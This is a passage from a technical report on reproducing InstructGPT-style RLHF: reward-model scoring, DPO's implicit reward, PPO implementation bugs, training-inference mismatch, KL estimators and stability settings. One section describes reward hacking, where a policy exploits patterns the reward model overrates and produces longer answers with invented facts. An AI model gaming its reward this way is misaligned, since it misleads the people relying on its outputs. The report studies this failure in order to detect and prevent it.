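Both descriptions could fit the same rule, which selects the token just before the padding. That is the end token if the program keeps it in the response, or the last word if an earlier step has already replaced the end token with padding. Anyone who wants to match OpenAI can check by running its code on a known response and printing the token at the selected position. The answer matters most for someone using a reward model that OpenAI trained. A new reward model can probably learn to score at either position, as long as the program reads the same position in training and in PPO.

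Using the same token for ending and padding causes a second problem. The rule treats the end token as the first padding token and takes the score from the last word before it. The reward model therefore cannot distinguish a finished response from one that was cut off at the same word.

Padding on the left can also break the rule. The script by vwxyzjn searches the prompt and response together for the first padding token. If the prompt has padding on the left, the search stops at position 0, and stepping back one gives −1, which in Python means the last position. The script still reads the right token because it generates and scores one response at a time, so a finished response ends at the last position. In a batch, shorter responses would have padding there, and the script would read a meaningless number. Searching only the response avoids this.

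The end marker can probably be any special token. Hugging Face cites a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI's newer GPT systems read the score at a token reserved for the reward.

### Where zero lies

The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Across four seeds of Hugging Face's 2.8-billion-parameter reward model, the mean score on the validation data had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while accuracy varied by only 0.3 percentage points. The highest and lowest scores shifted by about as much as the mean, as would be expected if each seed produced a different zero point.

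After training the reward model, Hugging Face used it to score the reference summaries in the SFT dataset and subtracted their mean from the model's scores, as OpenAI had done in 2020. A positive score then means that the model rates a summary above the average human-written one. The shift does not affect which of two summaries scores higher, but it matters wherever the program assigns a fixed score. For example, giving a response without an end token a score of −1 would not penalize it if ordinary summaries averaged −3.

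OpenAI's 2019 code went further and fixed the scale as well. As Hugging Face describes, it scores samples from the pretrained model, then computes a multiplier and an offset that give them a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

$$r' = g\,r + b, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the original scores. The program does this before and after training the reward model.

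The 2020 method shifts the reward model's scores without rescaling them, so their spread can differ from one reward model to another. In the 2024 reproduction, the scores had an average standard deviation of 1.36 for the 2.8-billion-parameter models and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion-parameter ones. Both sizes used a β of 0.05, so the KL penalty was about 40% stronger relative to the scores for the smaller models. Hugging Face did not test whether rescaling the scores would have improved the final summaries.

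### One pass, with each ranking kept together

Every project here that reports the number of epochs trained its reward model for only one, on preference data such as the HH dataset or the Reddit comparisons. Hugging Face traces this choice to OpenAI's 2019 work, where one task had only about 5,000 human labels and the model could have memorized them on a second pass. OpenAI did see such overfitting with InstructGPT.

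The risk of overfitting also explains how InstructGPT handles rankings. A labeler who ranks nine responses produces 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset would train the model on each response in eight separate updates per epoch, much like training for eight epochs. OpenAI tried this and found that the reward model overfitted after one pass. OpenAI then treated all the pairs from a prompt as one batch element, so that they contribute to the same update. In its preprint, OpenAI reports much better validation accuracy and loss as a result, but gives no figures.

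Grouping also saves computation. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores in every pair, while processing the 36 pairs separately would take 72 scorings. Ouyang and colleagues mention only this benefit in the main text of the conference version. A reimplementer who relied on that passage could easily conclude that splitting the rankings into separate pairs would slow training but not harm the reward model.

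Most open reproductions could not have revealed the difference between grouped and shuffled training. Each prompt in the HH dataset comes with one preferred and one rejected reply, so $K = 2$ and there is only one pair to group or shuffle. The two procedures are then identical, and OpenAI's loss reduces to the ordinary pairwise loss. Testing the claim requires rankings of several responses to the same prompt, and two reward models trained on the same comparisons, one with the pairs grouped and one with them shuffled. A program that works well on HH may still overfit on rankings like OpenAI's.

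### Is DPO's implicit reward as accurate?

DPO can do without a separate reward model because of a mathematical relationship between a reward and the policy that best trades it off against the KL penalty. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

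where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses are compared. DPO puts this expression into the pairwise loss and trains the policy directly. Afterwards, anyone can use the policy as a reward model by checking which of two responses has gained more probability relative to the reference model.

Hugging Face compared this implicit reward with an explicit reward model on the Reddit summaries. It trained both for one epoch on the same comparisons in the same order, with the same batch size and learning rate. The implicit reward was less accurate on the validation data at all three model sizes, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Hugging Face reports that this finding held across four seeds.

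It suggests three causes but does not test them separately. The explicit reward model's loss applies only at the end token, while DPO's involves every token. DPO's loss also contains β, which Hugging Face set to 0.05 to match its PPO runs. Finally, DPO has to change many token probabilities to produce a difference that the explicit model can produce with its output layer.

The last two causes are connected. For one response to lead by 2 points at β = 0.05, the two responses' log-probability changes must differ by 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40. The median preferred and rejected summaries have 62 tokens combined. If the difference were spread evenly across those tokens, each token in the preferred summary would become about 1.9 times as likely, and the probability of each token in the rejected one would fall by the same factor. A larger β would require smaller changes and might narrow the gap.

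DPO's loss can also fall without the preferred response becoming more likely, because it depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. In Hugging Face's summarization runs, both rewards generally decreased during training.

This is a demanding test because the validation comparisons cover 241 distinct pairings of the models that wrote the summaries, while the training comparisons cover 47. A reward model therefore has to judge text from many unfamiliar sources, as it also must during PPO as the policy changes. DPO never uses its implicit reward to score new samples during training, so lower accuracy on this test does not by itself mean that DPO produces worse summaries. The lower accuracy is a reason to check a DPO model's accuracy before using it as the reward model in InstructGPT's second stage.

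## Which details of the reinforcement learning code have to be right?

Some parts of the third stage have to match the assumptions behind PPO's formulas. Other details are more flexible, since settings such as β and the batch size have a range of workable values, and the position of ε in Adam changes only the size of each update. A program that breaks one of PPO's assumptions may still run and even raise the reward, but it will not compute the quantities defined in the formulas. Several of these errors affect the probability ratio.

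### The ratio before the first update

PPO's probability ratio compares the current policy with the one that sampled the batch. Before the first update they are the same policy, so every ratio must equal 1.

Dropout breaks this rule. It zeroes different signals on each pass, so two passes through an unchanged network give different probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The network gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Five signals each add 0.4 to A's lead over B. Dropout of 0.2 removes each signal with 20% probability and multiplies the others by 1.25, so each remaining signal adds 0.5.

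| | Signals | A's lead | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 5 × 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Pass after sampling, two signals dropped | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.182 |
| Pass during the first update, none dropped | 5 × 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.076 |
| Ratio of the two dropout passes | | | 1.13 | 0.42 |

B's ratio is far below PPO's lower limit of 0.8, even though no weight has changed. If B has a negative advantage, clipping removes its gradient, as though training had already made B much less likely. If B has a positive advantage, its gradient shrinks to 42% of the correct size. The policy and the reference model are identical at the start of training, so the KL penalty should be zero, but dropout makes their probabilities differ.

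OpenAI turned dropout off for policy training in 2019, in both the paper and the code. Hugging Face did the same in its 2024 reproduction, and for consistency also turned it off in supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training. InstructGPT used dropout of 0.2 in supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use the PPO probability ratio that dropout would distort. Omitting dropout there departs from OpenAI's recipe but isn't an error, although it could matter more over InstructGPT's 16 epochs than over Hugging Face's single epoch. Hugging Face reports no PPO run with dropout left on, so how much it harms PPO training is unknown.

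Printing the ratios for the first minibatch is an easy test for this kind of bug, but it misses errors that affect both passes equally, because the ratio is still 1.

### Dividing by the sampling temperature

A missing temperature is one such error. To sample at temperature $\tau$, the program divides every logit $z$ by $\tau$ before computing probabilities:

$$\pi_\tau(a) = \frac{e^{z_a/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/\tau}}$$

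At a temperature of 0.7, A's logit lead over B grows from 2.0 to 2.86, and the probability of B falls from 0.119 to 0.054. A program that samples at this temperature but computes log-probabilities without dividing the logits by 0.7 gives B more than twice its sampling probability. If both passes contain this error, the ratios still start at 1, but PPO updates a different distribution from the one that produced the responses.

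OpenAI's 2019 code divides the logits by the sampling temperature before computing log probabilities. When Hugging Face left this step out in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse, though Hugging Face gives no figures. InstructGPT sampled at temperature 1, where the division has no effect, so the bug could go unnoticed in code that copies its settings until someone lowers the temperature. Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction samples at 0.7, so it needs the division.

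Top-p sampling causes a similar problem. It excludes the least likely tokens and raises the probabilities of the rest, so a token with a probability of 0.60 might have a 0.67 chance of being drawn. OpenAI's 2019 code avoids this by sampling from the whole vocabulary. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, recommend recording each token's probability under the distribution it was sampled from. They also recommend passing token IDs rather than text to the training program, because converting a response to text and back can change how it splits into tokens.

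### Token positions in a padded batch

The padding on the left of a prompt pushes the real tokens to the right, so the program has to correct the position numbers that GPT-2 receives with them. Hugging Face works through a case with two padding tokens, the prompt "usually" and the response ", he would":

| | Padding | Padding | usually | , | he | would |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
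| Corrected positions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the position count includes padding, the probability of a response depends on how much padding its prompt received, and so on the longest prompt in the batch. With the corrected positions, Hugging Face's code produced logits within about 0.0001 of those from OpenAI's program. This is good evidence that the correction is right, but it doesn't show how much a wrong count would harm training.

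This is easy to get wrong with Hugging Face's library because its text-generation function corrects the positions itself. When Hugging Face also passed corrected positions to that function, generation collapsed, so its code passes them only when computing probabilities for existing text. A program that omits them there would generate text normally but compute the wrong probabilities for it.

### Where the value model starts

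In OpenAI's 2019 code, the output layer for value predictions starts with its weights at zero, so the initial prediction is zero at every token. For a three-token response with a score of 0.4, no KL penalty and $\lambda = 0.95$, the initial advantages are 0.361, 0.380 and 0.400. Every token gets nearly the whole score as credit, which is crude but harmless.

InstructGPT and the 2020 summarization work instead start the value model as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions are odd. For the summary ending "leave me alone?", the reward model's outputs would give one-step advantage estimates, without a KL penalty, of 2.10 for "alone", 2.07 for "?" and only 0.41 for the end token. The largest estimates come from outputs that the reward model's training never made meaningful.

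Hugging Face nevertheless reports that starting from the reward model can greatly improve the policy's first gradients and reduce drift. It bases this on earlier research and did not compare the two methods itself. The advantage probably comes from the copied inner layers, which already distinguish good summaries from bad ones, rather than from the first predictions.

PPO's formulas allow either starting point for the value model, since training corrects its predictions in both cases. This choice is closer to tuning than the others here. The reward model's zero point does need care. Hugging Face sets it with a shift stored in the output layer's bias, so the value model inherits the shift. A program that applied the shift elsewhere would start the value model with a constant error.

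### Responses that never end

If a response reaches the length limit without an end token, the reward model still outputs a number, but nothing in its training gives that number a meaning. Hugging Face handles this with what it calls the "EOS trick":

1. The policy generates a fixed number of tokens and continues even after an end token. The number was 48 in OpenAI's summarization work and is 53 in Hugging Face's reproduction.
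2. The program finds the first end token and replaces everything after it with padding.
3. The reward model scores the shortened response at the end token. If there is no end token, the program replaces the score with −1.

The rule gives every response a defined score and is meant to discourage responses that run past the limit. Hugging Face inferred it from OpenAI's released summarization model, whose summaries always had fewer than 48 tokens and finished with an end token. The −1 comes from the 2019 code, which gave that score to responses without a period in the right place. Hugging Face suspects that OpenAI kept the method in 2020 but has not confirmed this.

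Hugging Face's own 2023 post contradicts the first step by describing OpenAI's 2020 code as stopping at the end token. The difference hardly matters for training, because the second step discards the extra tokens and generating them only wastes computation. The −1 affects what the policy learns, and it is also an inference.

Whether −1 is a penalty depends on the reward model's zero point. Hugging Face's largest reward model gave scores of −3.4 and −4.0 to two complete summaries that Hugging Face prints from its 1-billion-parameter SFT model. The policy would have gained more than 2 points by failing to finish either. Unfinished summaries did not become common in Hugging Face's final models, but someone using another reward model should compare −1 with the scores of typical SFT responses before training.

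### When generation and training use different software

In newer systems, a fast engine such as vLLM generates the responses, and separate software computes the gradients. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the two can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. For some tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the training software gave 0.

Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. The engines use different low-level code, and even within one engine the order of addition may depend on the batch size. The differences accumulate through the model's layers. They are usually tiny, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which they changed the most likely next word. After "The problem states",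 vLLM continued with "that", while the training software gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

To see what this does to PPO, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ratios. Multiplied together, they give the full change from the distribution that generated the token to the one in training:

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{update ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}$$

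PPO is designed to limit the update ratio, while the mismatch ratio should always be 1. If the training software recomputes the old probabilities, PPO uses only the update ratio, which starts at 1 even when there is a mismatch, so the mismatch stays hidden. If the software uses the generation engine's probabilities instead, PPO uses the product of the two ratios, which can differ from 1 before any update.

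Unlikely tokens suffer most. If the engines' log-odds for a token differ by $\varepsilon$ and the training software gives it probability $p$, the mismatch ratio is

$$p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

In the dropout example, the two passes differ by 1 in log-odds, so the same formula gives a ratio of 1.13 for the likely token and 0.42 for the unlikely one.

### How much damage the mismatch does

The best evidence comes from an engine called VeXact, which the researchers behind the zero-mismatch study built to match their training software bit for bit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, which uses PPO's clipped ratio, and compared three arrangements:

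| Generation engine | Source of the old probabilities | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Same in both engines | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM | Recomputed by the training software | Fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to near zero |
| vLLM | Passed on by vLLM | Fell to about 0.4 |

Runs with other random seeds and a Llama model led to the same conclusion. The mismatch can also ruin training without a faulty ratio. The researchers tested REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without PPO's ratio or clipping, on a 30-billion-parameter model. Training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 in the vLLM run, while the VeXact run reached 0.753.

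Passing vLLM's probabilities to the training software corrects the denominator of the probability ratio, but the gradient still comes from the training software. An update can therefore raise a token's probability in the training software without raising it in vLLM. In a short test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

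Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) examines the ratio on a deliberately easy task, rewarding a small model for shorter responses. vLLM used BF16, a number format with about 8 significant bits, while the training software used the much more precise FP32. The model failed to learn at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. By step 50, the difference in precision had changed the ratio by more than 10% for about a quarter of the tokens. PPO then clipped tokens whose probability had not really changed, which Hugging Face calls "phantom clipping".

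Hugging Face next removed the precision error from the ratio but kept the FP32 gradients, and the model learned. This is strong evidence that the ratio caused the failure. Raising the learning rate tenfold also worked, as did running both engines in the same precision, except in a run that stored the weights themselves in BF16. That run probably failed because updates of about $10^{-6}$ are too small to change most weights in that format.

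The same problem can appear in large models. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) relays a Fireworks report of a GLM-5.2 run in which clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens and the reward collapsed near step 20. A run with exactly matching engines clipped no tokens and remained stable.

### Correcting the mismatch

One remedy is to make the training and inference engines produce matching results. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to BF16's rounding errors and propose using FP16, which has more significant bits. VeXact goes further by running the same calculations in the same order in both engines, which is somewhat slower.

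Yao, Liu and colleagues instead multiply each token's loss by its mismatch ratio, up to a fixed cap. OpenRLHF and veRL have adopted this method, called truncated importance sampling. The cap is necessary because a few tokens have enormous ratios. Yu and colleagues took measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and found that their bound on the gradient error was more than 20 times as high with the exact correction as with none. In the VeXact experiments, capping the ratios and discarding the worst-matched responses gave results close to those of matching engines.

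Responses from outdated weights need different treatment. To save time, some systems let the generation engine fall several updates behind. Li and colleagues found that the numerical error stays about the same during training, while the error from old weights grows with each update. A correction that worked well for a low-precision engine failed badly when the weights were 40 steps old.

Most of this research uses GRPO or similar algorithms on mathematics or other tasks with automatic rewards. PPO with a learned reward model uses the same ratio, so the mechanism applies to InstructGPT's third stage, but these experiments do not measure how serious it would be there. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models than in dense models such as GPT-2 or Pythia. Hugging Face's 2024 reproduction used one library for both generation and training, which avoids much of the difference.

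### Estimating the KL penalty

Researchers call the estimate in OpenAI's KL penalty k1. Many programs use another estimate, k3, which, unlike k1, is never negative for a single token. With $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for a token, the two are

$$k_1 = -\log q, \qquad k_3 = q - 1 - \log q$$

For ", he would", the example from the start of the report, they give:

| Token | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|
| , | −0.332 | 0.062 |
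| he | −0.043 | 0.001 |
| would | 0.635 | 0.165 |
| Total | 0.261 | 0.228 |

Both estimates equal the KL divergence when averaged over many responses from the policy. But training uses the gradient, and differentiating a correct estimate does not always give a correct estimate of the gradient. The result also depends on where the program puts the penalty. InstructGPT puts it in the reward, where it is a fixed number that affects the advantages. If the penalty is in the loss instead, the program differentiates it directly.

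Putting k1 in the loss is the clearest mistake. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of k1 is just the gradient of $\log \pi$, and its average over the policy's own responses is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise. The program can log a sensible KL estimate while doing nothing to keep the policy near the reference model.

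Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems:

| Estimate | Location | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | Wrong | Stable |

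The last combination is common in GRPO programs. It still pulls the policy toward the reference model, but it minimizes the divergence with the roles of the two models reversed. With β at 0.05, Qwen scored about 6% higher on mathematics tests with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, and 19% higher on science questions outside the training subject. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. All four gains are relative and averaged over several tests.

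Another option is k2, half the square of k1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that k2 gives the correct gradient when placed in the loss, even though its value does not correctly estimate the KL divergence.

These results assume that the current policy generated the responses, which is strictly true only for the first of InstructGPT's eight updates on each batch. Shah and colleagues also checked answers automatically and used no value model, unlike InstructGPT. But their ranking held when older versions of the policy generated the responses, and they found no reason to abandon OpenAI's choice of k1 in the reward.

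### Strength of the evidence

The table starts with the details that have the strongest experimental support.

| Detail | What goes wrong otherwise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities in generation and training | False clipping, gradients that do not improve the deployed policy | Controlled runs on several models, but not with InstructGPT's full method |
| k1 in the reward | Biased or missing pull toward the reference model | Derivation, plus training runs on two main models |
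| Corrected positions with left padding | Probabilities that depend on the amount of padding | Logits match OpenAI's code; no training comparison |
| Logits divided by the temperature | Updates to a distribution that did not produce the responses | Derivation and one informal test without figures |
| Dropout off during PPO | Ratios other than 1 before the first update | Derivation and OpenAI's 2019 code; no training comparison |
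| Value model started from the reward model | Poorer early gradients | OpenAI's choice and earlier research that Hugging Face cites |
| Score of −1 without an end token | Meaningless scores for unfinished responses | Inferred from OpenAI's 2019 code and the outputs of its 2020 model |

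## Which settings keep the reinforcement learning stage stable?

Correct PPO code can still ruin the model if its settings let the policy exploit the reward model. Zheng and colleagues, from Fudan University and ByteDance, tested many of these settings. Most of their runs trained a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters on 28,000 prompts, in batches of 128 responses. They stopped each run once they could compare it with the others, and they judged most variants by their training curves. The results are therefore better evidence about stability than about the quality of the final model.

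### Signs of a failing run

In the plain PPO run that raised the reward without improving the responses, the policy had learned a few patterns that the reward model overrated, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. Measurements other than the reward and the losses did reveal the problem. The policy moved away from the SFT model in KL divergence, its responses grew longer, and their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model:

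$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

If the policy gives each token it writes a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives each a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. A sharp fall in perplexity means the policy now gives the tokens it writes probabilities close to 1, as happens when it repeats stock phrases.

The reward model's errors help explain the longer responses. Zheng and colleagues looked at the Chinese test pairs on which the reward model disagreed most with the human annotators. The answer it scored higher was notably longer than the one people preferred, and often contained invented facts.

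Length and perplexity changed in similar ways early in training under every method the researchers tried, including the stable ones, so longer responses are not proof of collapse. The warning sign is a trend that continues. One run with tightly limited rewards looked stable when it ended, but all its measurements were still climbing, and the researchers expected it to collapse with more training.

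The distribution of scores on held-out prompts stayed roughly the same during stable training but developed a long tail after collapse. Zheng and colleagues argue that prompts differ in how much reward a good answer can earn, so the best policy probably appears before the collapse. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest average reward may therefore select a collapsed model.

A reward model's accuracy can be just as misleading. After 200 training steps, about a fifth of an epoch, one reward model was about as accurate as after a full epoch, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step version.

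### Constraints on the policy

Zheng and colleagues conclude that constraints on the policy matter most for stability. They compared several:

| Constraint | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | Deducts reward as the policy leaves the reference model | Stable in long runs |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards the policy for spreading probability over more tokens | Stable with the right settings, but a 10% change in one threshold made training fail |
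| Reference model as the old policy in PPO's ratio | Measures every update from the SFT model | Fluctuated late in training |
| PPO's clipping range | Limits the incentive to change a token's probability within one batch | Different values made little difference |

Adding the KL penalty to the third method made training even steadier, but the final policy was worse. In a separate test of several values of β, weaker penalties gave higher rewards and took the policy further from the SFT model. Every run in that test fluctuated at the start.

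As expected, PPO's clipping range has only a weak effect, because clipping does not stop the policy from drifting far from the SFT model through many small steps.

Part of the evidence is circular, because the penalty reduces KL divergence, which is also one of the measures of stability. Perplexity and response length are more independent checks. Zheng and colleagues also report that responses could improve a great deal while KL divergence stayed close to zero, so a strong constraint does not rule out useful learning.

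### Why β does not transfer between projects

Published values of β differ by a factor of 50. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) modified PPO to treat a group of consecutive tokens as one action. Its 7-billion-parameter summarizer trained unstably at a β of 0.05 and more steadily at 0.01. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) used 0.001 to train five models with PPO on the HH dataset's prompts.

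| Study | Task | β |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 0.05 |
| Hugging Face | Summaries | 0.05 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Assistant replies | 0.05 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Instructions | 0.02 |
| Chai and colleagues | Summaries, 7 billion parameters | 0.01, after 0.05 proved unstable |
| Havrilla and colleagues | Summaries and assistant replies | 0.005 in the main text, 0.01 in the appendix |
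| Glass and colleagues | Assistant replies | 0.001 |

Chai and colleagues found training more stable with a weaker penalty, which seems to contradict the advice to constrain the policy. They offer no explanation, and their table of settings still lists 0.05 for this model. Glass and colleagues were studying whether training undoes earlier edits to a model's behavior and did not vary β, so their work shows only that 0.001 can work in runs of about 420 steps.

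Much of the variation may arise because the spread of scores differs between reward models, and β has to grow in proportion to that spread to keep the same balance.

Response length matters too, because the penalty adds up over tokens. If the policy's log-probabilities exceed the reference model's by 0.2 per token on average, then at β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.5 points for a 50-token summary and 2.5 points for a 250-token answer. A β that suits summaries could therefore make the penalty outweigh the score of a long answer.

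The effect of β also depends on the amount of training. At β = 0.05, the theoretically best policy multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{1/0.05} = e^{20}$, or about 485 million, when the first scores one point higher. If training stops far short of this optimum, the final policy depends on the learning rate and the number of updates as well as on β. Two projects with the same reward model and β could therefore get different amounts of drift.

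### The adaptive controller

OpenAI's 2019 method avoids a fixed β by setting a target for the KL divergence. After each batch, it computes the relative error and adjusts β:

$$e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL} - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

β rises and strengthens the penalty when the policy has drifted beyond the target, and falls when the policy is closer than the target.

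The limits on $e$ make the controller slow. In the GPT-2 XL run whose KL divergence reached 17.5 against a target of 6, the relative error was 1.9, but the controller would have clipped it to 0.2 and raised β by only 2% per batch. At that rate, β takes 35 batches to double. The controller can correct a gradual drift, but a sudden spike can do damage before β has risen enough to correct it.

A KL target does not depend on the scale of the reward scores, so it should transfer between reward models better than a fixed β, though it still depends on response length. Stiennon et al. and Hugging Face used a fixed β. Havrilla et al. list a target KL of 6 in their appendix but describe the penalty in their dialogue runs as constant. They also write that β can be lower for dialogue than for summaries, although the main text gives 0.005 for both. Anyone copying trlX's settings therefore has to check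 the code or tune β again.

### Rescaling rewards and advantages

Rescaling the rewards is another way to limit large updates. Zheng and colleagues found that dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation did not help, because PPO training went much the same with and without it. Havrilla and colleagues also divided by a running standard deviation, without subtracting the mean. They write in their main text that this "significantly improves performance" but call it "a small boost" in the appendix, and they give no figures for either statement.

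Rescaling the scores before applying the KL penalty changes the penalty's effective strength. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 2, dividing by it halves them, which has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β. A fair test of rescaling would adjust β to compensate, since any apparent benefit may otherwise come from the stronger penalty.

Zheng and colleagues got steadier training from a stricter method, which subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and then clips the result:

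$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma(r)},\; -\delta,\; \delta\right)$$

A small δ discards a lot of information. With δ = 0.3, the value used in the run that was still drifting when it ended, about three quarters of normally distributed scores would be clipped to one of the two limits. The clipped scores would still separate below-average responses from above-average ones, but often not good responses from excellent ones. A larger δ allowed higher rewards later in training, though the researchers caution that this does not imply better responses. They recommend combining loose clipping with other constraints.

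Normalizing and clipping the advantages had a similar effect, but the limits were harder to choose, so Zheng and colleagues prefer to adjust the rewards. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) names advantage normalization as one of three key factors in PPO's performance. This is compatible with the finding of Zheng and colleagues, which concerns tight limits on the advantages rather than the ordinary normalization that trlX also uses.

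These methods can interfere with one another. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, changes to the advantages conflicted with changes to the value model's loss. Training converged when they scaled the rewards and clipped the value loss, and also when they normalized and clipped both the rewards and the advantages without clipping the value loss.

### Reward whitening and shorter summaries

Hugging Face tested the whitening used in OpenAI's 2019 code on the summarization task. It rescales each minibatch of rewards to unit variance and then restores the original mean:

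$$r' = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu$$

Whitening produced shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written references less often. But among summaries of similar length, the models did about equally well with and without whitening, so the lower win rate seems to come from the change in length. GPT-3.5 may simply favor longer summaries, or longer summaries may be more useful because they cover more of the post.

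Whitening may shorten summaries because the formula can turn a token's zero reward into a small penalty, though Hugging Face did not test this explanation. OpenAI's code whitens the rewards of individual tokens, nearly all of which are close to zero. If every response in a batch has 50 tokens, a score of 2.5 at the last token and no KL penalty, the mean reward is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.35. Whitening then turns the 2.5 into 7.05 and each zero into −0.093.

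The total is still 2.5, but each additional token now lowers it by 0.093. Ten extra tokens lower it as much as losing a third of a point on the original score would. This length penalty appears when the average reward is positive, whereas a negative average would reward longer text. Dividing by the standard deviation alone avoids this side effect because rewards of zero stay at zero. Subtracting a mean from the score of each whole response, as in the clipped version above, also avoids a per-token penalty.

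### Preparing the value model

OpenAI initialized the value model from the reward model, but this may matter less than its prominence in later code suggests. Zheng and colleagues compared it with initializing from the SFT model with a random output layer. Both converged to similar results, differing mainly in how stable the metrics were early in training.

Training the value model before PPO begins helped more. The program keeps the policy fixed and trains the value model on its responses until the prediction error is close to zero. Without this step, the first advantages come from a model that cannot yet predict the reward, and they push the policy in inconsistent directions. Zheng and colleagues recommend this step instead of the usual learning-rate warmup, although it requires some extra computation.

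The policy's starting point mattered much more. When Zheng and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, PPO badly damaged the model's language ability. On the HH dataset, Havrilla and colleagues found that their smaller models also needed supervised fine-tuning, but those with about 6 billion and 20 billion parameters learned to raise the reward without it and kept most of their benchmark performance. One possible reason is that trlX's standard setup trained only eight layers, which itself constrains the policy. The base models and data also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

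### The PPO-max recipe

Zheng and colleagues combined their preferred choices into a version of PPO they call PPO-max:

| Part | Choice in PPO-max | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Normalized with a running mean and variance, then clipped | Steadier, but not enough for long runs |
| Policy | KL penalty on each token | Kept long runs stable |
| Value model | Copied from the reward model and trained before PPO | Steadier start |
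| Value loss | Clipped, to limit changes in the predictions | Conflicted with some changes to the advantages |
| Gradients | Scaled down when their overall size exceeds a limit | No clear difference |
| Stored responses | Small buffer, so that updates use recent samples | Simulating an unlimited buffer caused late fluctuations |
| Pretraining text | Mixed in, as in PPO-ptx | Reduced the loss of accuracy on a Chinese exam benchmark |

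Training with PPO-max remained stable for 10,000 steps. Human annotators preferred the resulting model's responses to those of the SFT model, although it still trailed ChatGPT. These results support the recipe as a whole but do not show that every part is necessary.

PPO-max combines normalized, clipped rewards with a clipped value loss, which is not one of the two combinations that converged in the earlier test. It also adds the KL penalty and a prepared value model, so whether the smaller settings conflict may depend on what else constrains training. A setting copied from one row of the table may therefore not have the same effect in another program.

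### Batch size and early stopping

Havrilla and colleagues found PPO especially sensitive to batch size and recommend at least 128 responses per batch. Larger batches average out more of the random variation between samples, which made the team's results vary less between runs. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so using four times as many responses roughly halves it. Xu and colleagues also list large batches among their key factors.

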